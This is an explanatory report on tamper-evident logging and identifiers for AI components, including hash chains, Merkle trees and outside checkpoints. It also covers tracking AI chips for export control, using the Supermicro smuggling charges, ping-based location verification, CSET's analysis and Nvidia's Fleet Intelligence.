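# Identifying and Logging AI Components to Trace Failures and Restrict Access

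## What identifiers and audit trails are and what makes them checkable

An AI system in use is made of separable components. Chips do the arithmetic. A model file stores the numbers that training produced. A harness, the software that runs the model as an agent, feeds it text, calls outside tools for it and usually writes the log. An identifier is a unique string or key that refers to one component and stays with it over time. An audit trail is a time-ordered record of what a component did, kept so that others can check it later. Aircraft and bank transfers have had both for decades. Software that acts by itself is newer, and people who want to know what it did often have only what the system itself reports.

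Suppose an office manager asks an AI purchasing agent, which has access to online shops and a company card, for 40 boxes of printer paper, and 400 arrive. The fault could lie in the request or in any of the components below. One of these components is the agent instance, a single running copy of the agent with its own user, instructions and history.

| Possible source | A way it could turn 40 into 400 | A record that would help |
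|---|---|---|
| Chip | A defect corrupts a calculation without crashing the machine | Which chip ran the job, and a rerun on a different one |
| Model file | The operator loaded an altered or outdated copy | A fingerprint of the file in use that day |
| Harness | It retried a slow request nine times and placed ten orders | Every call the harness made, with times |
| Tool | The shop's ordering tool counts cartons of ten boxes, and its description omits this | The tool's version and the exact values it received |
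| Agent instance | This running copy carried over "400" from an earlier job | The history of that one copy |
| Human instruction | The manager typed 400 | The original message, in a record the agent cannot edit |

Customers may have to pay for a shopping agent's mistake whatever caused it. Thubron, in *Target puts customers on the hook for AI shopping assistant errors*, reported that the American retailer changed its terms on 22 March 2026. Once a customer authorises its shopping agent, the terms treat any purchase the agent makes as the customer's own, though the normal returns policy still applies. Such a clause settles who pays without establishing what happened. In other cases, who pays may depend on what can be proved. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* describes a dispute between four parties, all of whom could be sincere: the merchant trusted the order, the payment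 firm saw a valid channel, the platform points to the agent's settings, and the customer never meant to permit the purchase.

Identifiers and records have three uses in such a case. One is failure attribution, which means finding out afterward which component caused the bad outcome and at which step. This requires a detailed history from every component that might be responsible.

Detecting unauthorised use requires comparing that history with a statement of what someone permitted. In many systems this statement is a grant, a permission issued by an authorization server that specifies who may do what and for how long. An order for 400 boxes can break a spending limit even when every component works correctly, and an order for exactly 40 may come from a thief with stolen credentials. Visa is building payment systems for AI agents with spending limits and approval controls, according to KSL's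 *Your AI can shop for you*.

Shutting off a component can work without a log of its past actions. The shop, card network or cloud provider has to recognise the component when it requests service and refuse the request.

### Labels and bindings

A national register ties an aircraft's tail number to a particular airframe and owner. Anyone could repaint the number, but it still works as an identifier because controllers, airports and inspectors keep comparing aircraft with the register, and an aircraft is hard to hide. The serial number on a server's sticker is less reliable, because someone can move the sticker to another machine and the swap may go unnoticed until somebody opens the case.

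A secret key inside a chip is much harder to move. The key is a long random number stored in circuits designed never to release it, and the chip uses it to prove its identity. Moving that identity to another chip requires breaking into the silicon. A binding is whatever ties an identifier to its component so that nobody can simply move it to another.

Public-key signatures make the hidden number useful. They rely on a pair of keys, a private key that stays inside the component and a public key that anyone may have. The component uses the private key to turn a message into a signature, a string of digits that fits only that message. Anyone can then use the public key to check that the signature fits the message. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. Nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

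A valid signature on an old message proves little about who is present now, since anyone can copy and resend the message. So the verifier uses challenge and response, in which it sends a fresh random number and asks for that number back with a signature. Only a holder of the private key can produce the signature, and an old reply fails because it contains a different number. If the signed reply also states what the component is and what software it is running, it is an attestation.

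A correct reply to a challenge shows only that the responder has access to the key. A key in an ordinary file can be copied like any other file, so a software agent's identity is only as secure as the protection around its key. A model file cannot answer a challenge at all because it is inert data. Accountability also fails if a component can discard its name. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), which describes a system for exposing faulty computers in networks with many owners, therefore requires each computer to have a key pair tied to a unique identifier. Otherwise, a machine that others have caught could return under a new name.

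### Building a log that shows tampering

Scientists long recorded and dated their ideas in laboratory notebooks with numbered, sewn-in pages. Tearing out a page or squeezing in a line leaves marks, and a notary who regularly stamps the notebook serves as an outside witness. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) began with this practice and observed that a digital file lacks both protections, because someone can edit it without leaving a mark on the disk. They wanted evidence that depended only on the data.

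The main tool in this time-stamping scheme was the cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called its hash or fingerprint. The function is easy to compute, and nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same output. A client could therefore keep the document private and send the time-stamping service only the fingerprint. The service would add the date and sign the result.

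A signature does not stop a dishonest service from signing a false date. To prevent this, Haber and Stornetta put part of the preceding certificate into each new one. The service could not post-date a document, because it did not yet have the requests that would come just before the false date. It could not back-date one either, because other clients already held the certificates issued after the false date.

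A log that uses this idea is a hash chain. Write eᵢ for the i-th entry, hᵢ for its fingerprint and H for the hash function. Then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, eᵢ)

Each fingerprint depends on the entry beside it and on the fingerprint before it, and so on the whole log up to that point.

A toy version works with pencil and paper. Each entry has a number, and the starting fingerprint is 1. For each entry, we multiply the previous fingerprint by 7, add the entry's number, and divide by 97. The remainder is the next fingerprint.

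| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if entry 2 reads 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manager asks for 40 boxes | 40 | 47 | 47 |
| 2. Agent orders 400 boxes | 400 | 50 | 78 |
| 3. Shop returns order number 52 | 52 | 14 | 16 |
| 4. Card firm returns receipt 73 | 73 | 74 | 88 |

Someone who wants to hide the agent's mistake might change 400 to 40 in entry 2. An auditor who recomputes that entry's fingerprint then gets 78, but the log has 50. If the editor changes the 50 to 78, the fingerprint of entry 3 no longer matches, because the rule now gives 16 and the log has 14. Each correction moves the mismatch to the next entry. Once the editor changes the last fingerprint from 74 to 88, the log passes every internal check.

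The toy example has another weakness that real hash functions avoid. It has only 97 possible fingerprints, so an entry of 303 gives the same result as 400, and an editor could swap the two without recomputing anything. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has about 10⁷⁷ possible outputs. Haber and Stornetta pointed out that breaking the function behind a time-stamp casts doubt on every stamp already issued, whereas past transfers stay valid if the function behind a payment system is broken. Their remedy was to stamp the old certificates again with a newer function before the old one is broken.

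### Why an outsider must hold a checkpoint

A computer can rebuild the chain in almost no time, and nothing inside the log can prevent this. The defence is a checkpoint, a fingerprint of the log at a given moment, held by someone who does not control the log. If the shop or an auditor wrote down "74 after four entries" on the day, they can compare it with the rebuilt log's 88 and see that the log was changed.

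The count in the note matters too, because a log can be cut short without breaking its chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes biosecurity screening for AI agents that design genomes, points out that every opening stretch of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. If the paper order's log were cut after entry 3, the shorter log would still look valid. In BioFirewall's release, one administrator controls both the log and the program that verifies it, and so could cut or rewrite the chain undetected. The software has a hook for sending fingerprints to a second party, but the release doesn't supply one. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes more generally that when an append-only log stays inside the operator's own domain, everyone still has to trust the operator.

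A checkpoint can be published in a newspaper. The company Surety has run a chain on Haber and Stornetta's design since 1995, and Decentralized Thoughts' *The first blockchain or how to time-stamp a digital document* (2020) shows Haber in 2018 holding a *New York Times* with the chain's latest fingerprint printed in it. If Surety changed earlier records, the chain would no longer match the fingerprint in the printed copies.

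Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, measured what each layer of protection adds when the log belongs to an AI agent. They tampered with synthetic logs of 10,000 entries at ten positions, including the last two. The hash chain alone exposed nine of ten edits and nine of ten deletions, missing only those at the final entry, which no later entry depends on. It exposed none of the ten forks, in which a log's keeper shows different people different histories that share a beginning. Adding checkpoints on a public blockchain exposed every attack. The 90% figure overstates the protection the chain gives on its own, because it assumes that the editor leaves the later fingerprints unchanged. An editor who recomputed them would evade the chain at all ten positions.

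More frequent checkpoints cost more, but they shorten the time in which an attacker's changes may go unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a design for robots controlled by language models, suggests a checkpoint after every privileged action in dangerous settings and one per mission in a low-risk simulator. Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that one checkpoint per 100 entries would cost $2.30 per 100,000 entries on a low-fee network built on top of Ethereum, and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At that frequency, an agent that writes one entry a second would have at most 100 seconds of history without outside protection.

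A blockchain is often unnecessary. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider a hash chain on write-once storage enough for internal audits, and a time-stamping authority or shared public log may be cheaper for two firms that can agree on one. They reserve the blockchain for parties that have not agreed on a neutral third party. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which moves an agent's permission checks onto a separate machine, gives operators the latest fingerprint on request, and they can copy it to outside storage that prevents changes to files.

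### Proving one entry among a million

A plain chain is slow to check because, to show that a checkpoint covers an entry, the log's keeper must supply everything between the two, which may be most of the log. Merkle trees shorten this proof. Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) introduced trees to time-stamping to reduce the storage and checking required.

The log's keeper can also hash each of the same four entries separately, giving f₁ to f₄. The keeper then hashes these in pairs, so that a = H(f₁, f₂) and b = H(f₃, f₄), and hashes the two results into a single root, H(a, b), which serves as the checkpoint. To prove that entry 2 belongs to the log, the keeper gives the auditor that entry and two hashes, f₁ and b, without revealing the other three entries. The auditor hashes the entry to get f₂, combines it with f₁ to get a, combines a with b, and checks that the result matches the root.

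Proving that an entry is in a Merkle tree log takes three hashes if the log has eight entries, four if it has sixteen, and one more for each further doubling. A log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes.

*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a working system built on this principle. To prove that a randomly chosen event was in a log of 80 million, a classic chain might need an 800-megabyte trace, while the prototype needed 3 kilobytes. The system's tree also gives short proofs that a later version of the log only added to an earlier one. An auditor who holds Monday's root and Friday's root can confirm that nothing logged up to Monday's root has changed, without reading the week's entries.

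Crosby and Wallach's assumptions suit AI agents, because the company that runs an agent often keeps its log as well. They did not trust the logger at all. They required at least one honest auditor, and they required clients to send each signed root to auditors immediately, before the clients could collude with the logger to alter past entries. "Tamper-evidence requires auditing," they wrote. If a logger knows that nobody will inspect an entry, it can change that entry without being caught, however strong the cryptography is.

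Schneier and Kelsey had addressed a milder case, in which a machine is trustworthy until someone breaks in. Their method appears in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* and the journal version, *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). The machine seals each entry with a secret key, hashes that key to make the next one, and erases the old key. The hash cannot be reversed, so an intruder who arrives after entry 100 finds only the key for entry 101 and cannot forge the first 100 entries. A trusted computer elsewhere has the starting key and can recompute every seal. The method protects entries made while the machine is offline and cannot send checkpoints.

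### What an unaltered log can leave out

Everything described so far protects integrity, which means that nobody has changed the recorded entries since they were written. A hash chain cannot show completeness, which means that everything that happened was recorded. If the harness never logs the order for 400 boxes, the chain is still valid, and every signature and checkpoint verifies.

Protecting a log's integrity doesn't ensure that its entries are true. Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that under their own scheme, an attacker who controls the machine can make it write anything to the log. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept the same limit and explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that attestation could help later by requiring the gateway through which an agent calls its tools to prove that it is running a known, unmodified program. Actions that bypassed the gateway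 would still go unrecorded.

The older remedy is to have a party outside the audited system keep its own record of the same events. In PeerReview, both the sender and the receiver log every message. The sender attaches a signed fingerprint covering its log entry, and the receiver checks it, logs the message and returns a signed acknowledgement. Each side then holds a checkpoint on the other's log. Other computers, acting as witnesses, collect these checkpoints, look for a log with two branches, and replay the recorded inputs through a reference copy of the software to see whether it produces the recorded outputs.

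The two-sided logging carries over to AI agents better than the replay does, because replay requires software that always responds to the same input in the same way, and language models usually generate text partly at random. PeerReview also cannot detect some errors, however the logs are arranged. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Both logs agree on the message, and only another station or a satellite image would show the error.

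For the printer paper, the shop and the card network are natural second writers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) uses an invented teaching case to show how such records combine. In it, a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends, and its written policy requires an approved grant for each email with an attachment. Three writers keep records: the agent, the authorization server that issues grants, and the mail gateway that every external email must pass through.

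All three records agree for one email. For the second email, the agent's log shows that a user clicked to confirm in the chat window, and the gateway shows the delivery, but the server has no matching grant. If the server's log is complete for the period, that one email disproves the firm's claim for the whole month. For the third, a storage migration has destroyed the server's log for the relevant hour, so the auditor should conclude that the case cannot be decided. Proving the claim is harder than refuting it because the auditor must account for every email the gateway delivered.

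The agent's own log could not have settled the second case, because it recorded only the click. The Hearsay experiment examines how far anyone can check a log that the agent itself writes. This question is relevant to the European Union's requirement that high-risk AI systems have automatic logging built in.

Revocation means cancelling an identifier, credential or licence so that others refuse the component service. It works only where someone checks. In PeerReview, correct computers refuse to deal with a computer under suspicion until it answers, and a human operator can withdraw the certificate of one that stays silent for months. If the office manager's company cancels the purchasing agent's credential, shops that ask for the credential will turn the agent away, but the company must also cancel the card to stop purchases at shops that ask only for a card number. If someone has copied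 a model file to a private computer, cancelling its identifier doesn't stop it from running there, because it runs without any outside check.

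## Tracking AI chips after the Supermicro smuggling charges

Governments already restrict exports of one AI component, the chip. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most advanced AI chips, and servers containing them, to China. Officials can hardly enforce this rule unless they can find out where a chip is after it is sold. In a 2026 criminal case, prosecutors allege a scheme to mislead officials with serial-number stickers.

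On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors made public an indictment of three men connected with Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI calculations. *Supermicro's cofounder was just arrested for allegedly smuggling $2.5 billion in GPUs* (Gerut, 2026) describes the charges against Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a Southeast Asian company to order servers as though for its own use. The servers went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan, and then to the Southeast Asian company. A logistics firm then allegedly removed the identifying packaging and sent the servers to China in unmarked boxes.

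The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. At least $510 million worth allegedly went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone, according to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*.

Prosecutors say the conspirators filled the company's warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas so that inspectors would believe the servers were there. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded Sun and another broker removing serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and putting them on the replicas. Prosecutors say the same replicas later deceived Commerce Department auditors. According to the indictment, as reported in The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, Sun helped stage replicas in December 2025 and made false statements to a Commerce officer during an inspection.

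Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts covering export controls, smuggling, defrauding the United States and obstruction of justice. He has an agreement with prosecutors and expects to be sentenced in September 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court had set his trial for 2 November. Chang remains a fugitive. In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer* still described the allegations as not established in court. Supermicro is not a defendant. It has dismissed Sun and cut ties with Liaw and Chang.

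If the prosecutors' account is right, the smugglers put genuine stickers on dummy servers. Nothing tied the stickers to the hardware, so an inspector who compared their numbers with Supermicro's sales list would have found a match for every box. If each GPU had contained a cryptographic key, the inspector could have plugged in a server and sent its chips a challenge. A dummy would have failed because it has no working chip to sign a reply.

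If all the real servers had left the warehouse, switching on a single server would have been enough to detect the dummies. A more careful smuggler might keep some real servers there. If a share d of a large stock is fake and an inspector switches on n servers at random, the chance of missing every dummy is (1 − d)ⁿ. When a fifth of the stock is fake, that chance is about 11% with ten tests and about 1% with twenty. This assumes that the inspector chooses the servers and that the owner has no time to bring real ones back for the inspection.

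False labels can also hide real chips. In a separate case, prosecutors charged Fanyue Gong, a New York resident, with hiring workers to replace Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, "SANDKYAN". An undercover agent watched the relabelling in a New Jersey warehouse on 12 May 2025, and agents seized more than $30 million of equipment the next day, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. A signing key in a chip would still have identified it despite the false label.

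US authorities secretly placed location trackers in some shipments they thought were likely to go to China, according to a Reuters investigation described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can reveal a shipment's route, but anyone who repacks the servers may find it and leave it behind.

Nobody knows how many chips take these routes. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Indictments and journalists have exposed just over ten schemes, which provide a minimum. The rest of the estimate comes from statistical models of undetected smuggling.

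### How a signed reply and a timer limit where a chip can be

A chip that signs a reply proves its identity without revealing its location. Ping-based location verification adds a timer. A ping is a short message that one computer sends to another to see how long the answer takes. The method works in five steps:

1. The manufacturer puts a private key inside the chip and records the matching public key.
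2. The buyer declares where the chip will run, and a registry stores that place beside the chip's identifier.
3. A landmark server, which is a trusted computer at a known location, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a timer.
4. The chip signs the number and sends it back.
5. The landmark stops the timer, checks the signature and converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Erich Grunewald, a researcher on chip smuggling, explained in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* that modern GPUs can already attest to their identity in this way, and that developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

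The conversion in the last step relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. If t is the time between sending the number and receiving the reply, and c is the speed of light, then

distance ≤ c × t ÷ 2

The division by two accounts for the signal's trip out and back. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 150 km of distance.

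Grunewald gives the example of a chip that should be in Malaysia. Suppose its owner has declared a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, about 315 km from a landmark in Singapore. The nearest large part of China, the island of Hainan, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. A signal needs just over 13 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Hainan and back, so if the chip replies faster than that, it can't be in Hainan or anywhere farther away.

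| Reply time at Singapore | Greatest possible distance | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 3 ms | 450 km | Kuala Lumpur, but not Jakarta, Ho Chi Minh City or Hainan |
| 8 ms | 1,200 km | Also Jakarta or Ho Chi Minh City, but not Hainan |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | Also Hainan, Hong Kong or Shenzhen |
| 40 ms | 6,000 km | Also Beijing |

A reply in 8 milliseconds shows that the chip is outside mainland China, but not that it is in Malaysia. A second landmark in Kuala Lumpur could confirm that it is, since a reply within one millisecond would mean the chip is within 150 km of the city.

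A smuggler can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it look closer than it is. To look closer to Singapore, a chip in Shenzhen would have to sign the random number before receiving it, which is impossible. A decoy computer in Kuala Lumpur doesn't help as long as the key stays in the chip, because the decoy must forward the number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature.

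A slow reply therefore proves little about where the chip is. It could be in Beijing, or in Kuala Lumpur on a congested or indirect connection. The time the chip takes to compute its signature also enlarges the circle. If signing takes 4 milliseconds, the radius grows by 600 km, unless the landmark can subtract the shortest time any such chip would need to sign.

Even when nobody is cheating, a reply takes longer than the formula's minimum, because light in glass fibre travels at roughly two-thirds of its speed in empty space and cables rarely run straight. Assuming ordinary internet speeds would allow for this and give a smaller circle, but it would also create an opening for smugglers. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, explains that a well-funded smuggler could use dark fibre, cable that carries no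 public traffic, to get replies back faster than the system expects and make a chip appear closer than it is. A circle based on the speed of light in empty space is larger, but a faster cable cannot make a chip outside it appear to be inside.

IAPS distinguishes finding a chip anywhere in the world from showing that it is outside a restricted country. The second is easier, and one fast reply to a landmark can be enough if the landmark is in the right place. Hanoi, for example, is only about 140 km from the Chinese border, so a landmark there would have to receive a reply in less than a millisecond, including the time for signing, to rule out China.

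If a chip that has always replied in 5 milliseconds starts taking 35, IAPS suggests that someone may have moved it, though the data centre may only have changed its network connection. A chip that stops replying also deserves attention, but chips fail, and some spend months in storage, where they can't answer a ping. The replicas in the Supermicro case allegedly stood in for servers in storage. To check that stored servers are real, someone has to visit the warehouse and switch one on.

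### CSET's comparison of the methods

The fullest public comparison of these methods is *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, published it in September 2026. The paper assesses whether each method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

They considered five groups of methods. Three are inspections done in person, by mail or by video. The other two are inventory management software and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, estimates from the networks around a chip, and pings. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. Every other method was not secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough.

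Pings are much less precise than the geolocation methods that CSET rejected, but they are more useful for export control because a smuggler cannot easily fake the result. IAPS estimates that satellite positioning is accurate to about 3 to 100 metres, and positioning from nearby cell towers or Wi-Fi routers to about 50 to 500 metres in most cities. Pings locate a chip only to within 10 to 1,000 km. But equipment costing about $200 can fake a GPS signal, and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. Methods that use cell towers or Wi-Fi rely on insecure public infrastructure and usually require an extra antenna on the chip.

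Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems repeatedly confirm that the others are still present. This would reveal a single server that had disappeared from its group. It cannot reveal where the group is, so a group that moved together could still pass. The Supermicro charges concern bulk orders that allegedly went to China in large batches.

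The CSET team simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate how many diverted chips each method would catch per dollar. Physical inspections caught no more chips per dollar than pings in any scenario. Pings also scale better, because an inspector has to travel to each new site while an existing landmark can query many more chips. CSET still wants inspections as a follow-up. Its companion cost analysis, summarised on CSET's *Export Controls* page, recommends a ping system with a few physical inspections.

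A chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. If each firm answered only for its own step, a chip could go missing between two of them. CSET recommends that a single body know where every chip should be and check that it is there, however often the chip changes hands. That body could be the chip designers, trusted third parties or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that enforces export controls. For the landmark and reporting servers, CSET prefers a third party that BIS has certified, to avoid conflicts of interest. A chip designer that ran them would be looking for violations among its own customers.

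CSET would start with a test period in which each company chooses its own method. BIS could then require the methods that worked best or let companies keep choosing.

CSET concludes that the United States could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only ping system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The estimates may differ partly because the two groups counted different things. Landmark servers and software are cheap compared with $2.5 billion of diverted hardware, but a national system also needs an up-to-date registry and staff to investigate alerts. IAPS acknowledged that it had not solved the hard problem of where to put the landmarks.

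CSET expects location verification to give investigators leads when chips turn up in the wrong place, and to force smugglers to spend money on evading it. The leads can help trace a diversion to its source, because a chip's last good reply and first bad one show roughly when it moved, and sales records show who held it then. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The report also warns that location verification has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention and reduce its net value.

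Some critics reject location tracking altogether. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025) argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale because chips sit inside servers in data centres that outsiders can't easily see into, and because a useful system would need vast infrastructure and reliable international cooperation. This argument is weaker against pings than against continuous tracking. A landmark can ping a chip wherever it is housed, as long as the chip can receive a number and return a signature, and an occasional reply is enough to rule out a country.

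The article's second objection is harder to answer. A GPU in Singapore might serve an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and its location would be the same in either case. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that chips rented abroad supply two-fifths of China's AI computing power. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that limits how much computing power Chinese firms can rent and requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Pings can help enforce the licences, but enforcing the rental limit requires records of who used the chips, and the cloud provider may be the only one that has them.

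### Identifying a chip without a stored key

Ping-based verification assumes that the key stays in the chip, but someone with physical access to the hardware may be able to extract it. A cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur that held the stolen key could answer every ping on time with a valid signature while the GPU ran in Shenzhen. The pings would then measure the distance to that computer instead of to the GPU.

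*GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026) proposes identifying each chip by its physical differences instead. No two GPUs are exactly alike, even of the same model, and certain test programs can measure the variation. The manufacturer would run these programs on every chip before selling it and record the results as the chip's fingerprint. Later, a trusted server would send the chip a unique challenge and have it run the programs again. The server would check that the result matched the record and arrived within the expected time.

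A file's fingerprint is a hash that comes out the same every time, but a chip's fingerprint is a physical measurement that varies a little from run to run. The server therefore needs a threshold for how close a match must be. A threshold that is too strict will reject genuine chips, while one that is too lenient may accept one chip in place of another.

Tee and Happel built a proof of concept that re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, which suggests that the differences between chips are real and measurable. The tests are much weaker evidence that the method would work for a registry of a million chips, where each GPU would have many more similar chips that the server could mistake for it. A practical system would also have to recognise a chip after years of heat and wear.

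Timing is another difficulty. Computing a signature is quick, but measuring the hardware may take longer, and any uncertainty about how long it takes makes the distance estimate less certain. If the test program's running time can vary by 10 milliseconds, the estimate could be off by 1,500 km, most of the way from Singapore to Hainan. The method therefore needs tests that both tell chips apart and run in a very predictable time.

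UnemploymentLabs, an independent research group, examined published model files to work out what kind of chip had trained them. Training starts from random numbers, and the way a GPU divides up the work of generating them leaves a statistical pattern in the finished file. Nvidia's Hopper chips have 132 processing blocks and its later Blackwell chips have 148 or 152, so their patterns differ. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* reported that the group found Blackwell patterns in several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4. The method can identify a chip's family but not the individual chip. The researchers say the findings do not show where the chips were or prove that anyone broke export rules, because the developers could have rented them abroad.

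### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's own tool

The main proposal in Congress for location checks is the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, his version required advanced chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its own version in March 2026, the month of the Supermicro indictment. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reported that John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the charges and called chip smuggling a major threat to national security.

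The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a mechanism that can reliably show whether an exported chip has gone to a prohibited destination. It leaves the choice of mechanism to the department. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) points out that the options include pings and periodic on-site audits. Rehman, a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so a company could prepare for the auditors. The Supermicro charges support this objection, because the alleged replicas would have been useful only to people who expected an inspection.

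In mid-November 2026, negotiators were still considering whether to include the bill in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Rehman expected the final text in December.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor who once designed chips, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that tracking was feasible. In an interview with MIT Technology Review, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), he recalled their reaction in technical discussions as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it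 to confirm his account.

Foster had taken the same view before those reports. In Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*, from May 2025, he said that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. Nvidia's own product is better evidence than a recollection of a private meeting. In December 2025, the company was demonstrating software that estimated a GPU's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Together with the H100 demonstration, this makes it hard to argue that the basic method is infeasible, though "untested" is still a fair objection to using it against smugglers who try to defeat it.

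That software, now called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026, mainly as a way for data centres to monitor the health of their GPUs (NVIDIA, 2026). A small program that the customer installs on each server sends measurements such as temperature, power use and hardware errors to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia has published the program's source code so that customers can audit it. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), the measurements include network delay and are signed with a certificate that Nvidia builds into each GPU during manufacture.

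The protection may be weaker for older chips. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool works with Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but provides cryptographic attestation only for Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Two of the three Nvidia models listed in the Supermicro indictment, the H100 and H200, are Hopper chips. For those, the tool would have to rely more on what the customer's own server reported.

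Fleet Intelligence was optional at first. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, judged it unlikely to stop smuggling because an operator with something to hide could decline to install it. In early November 2026, Nvidia reportedly made enrolment a condition for Southeast Asian cloud companies to become official partners, which get preferred access to its chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, enrolment remained voluntary outside the partner programme, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

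Nvidia went further on 30 November 2026, announcing that it would require neoclouds (cloud providers that specialise in AI computing) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reported that the announcement came a day before the company's chief executive was due to face House committees about chips diverted to China.

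Coverage on this scale partly addresses the feasibility objection, but it does not show how many smuggled chips the tool would catch. The 100,000 GPUs belong to customers who agreed to install it, and the estimate of chips smuggled in two years is more than four times as large. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* noted that Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties for refusing. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia also has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how it will verify locations during audits.

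If the Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case had been contractually required to enrol every server, thousands would have been missing from Nvidia's dashboard. The company could have replied that they were still in storage. Nvidia or Commerce would then have needed a deadline for switching them on and a reason to enforce it, and Nvidia would have been questioning a customer that had bought $2.5 billion of servers containing its chips. CSET's independent operator would avoid this conflict of interest.

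China's cybersecurity regulator has also questioned Nvidia over whether location features could serve as backdoors into secure systems. Nvidia denies that they could. In the United States, critics have compared location verification to the Clipper Chip, a government design from the 1990s that would have encrypted phone calls while letting officials obtain the keys, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*.

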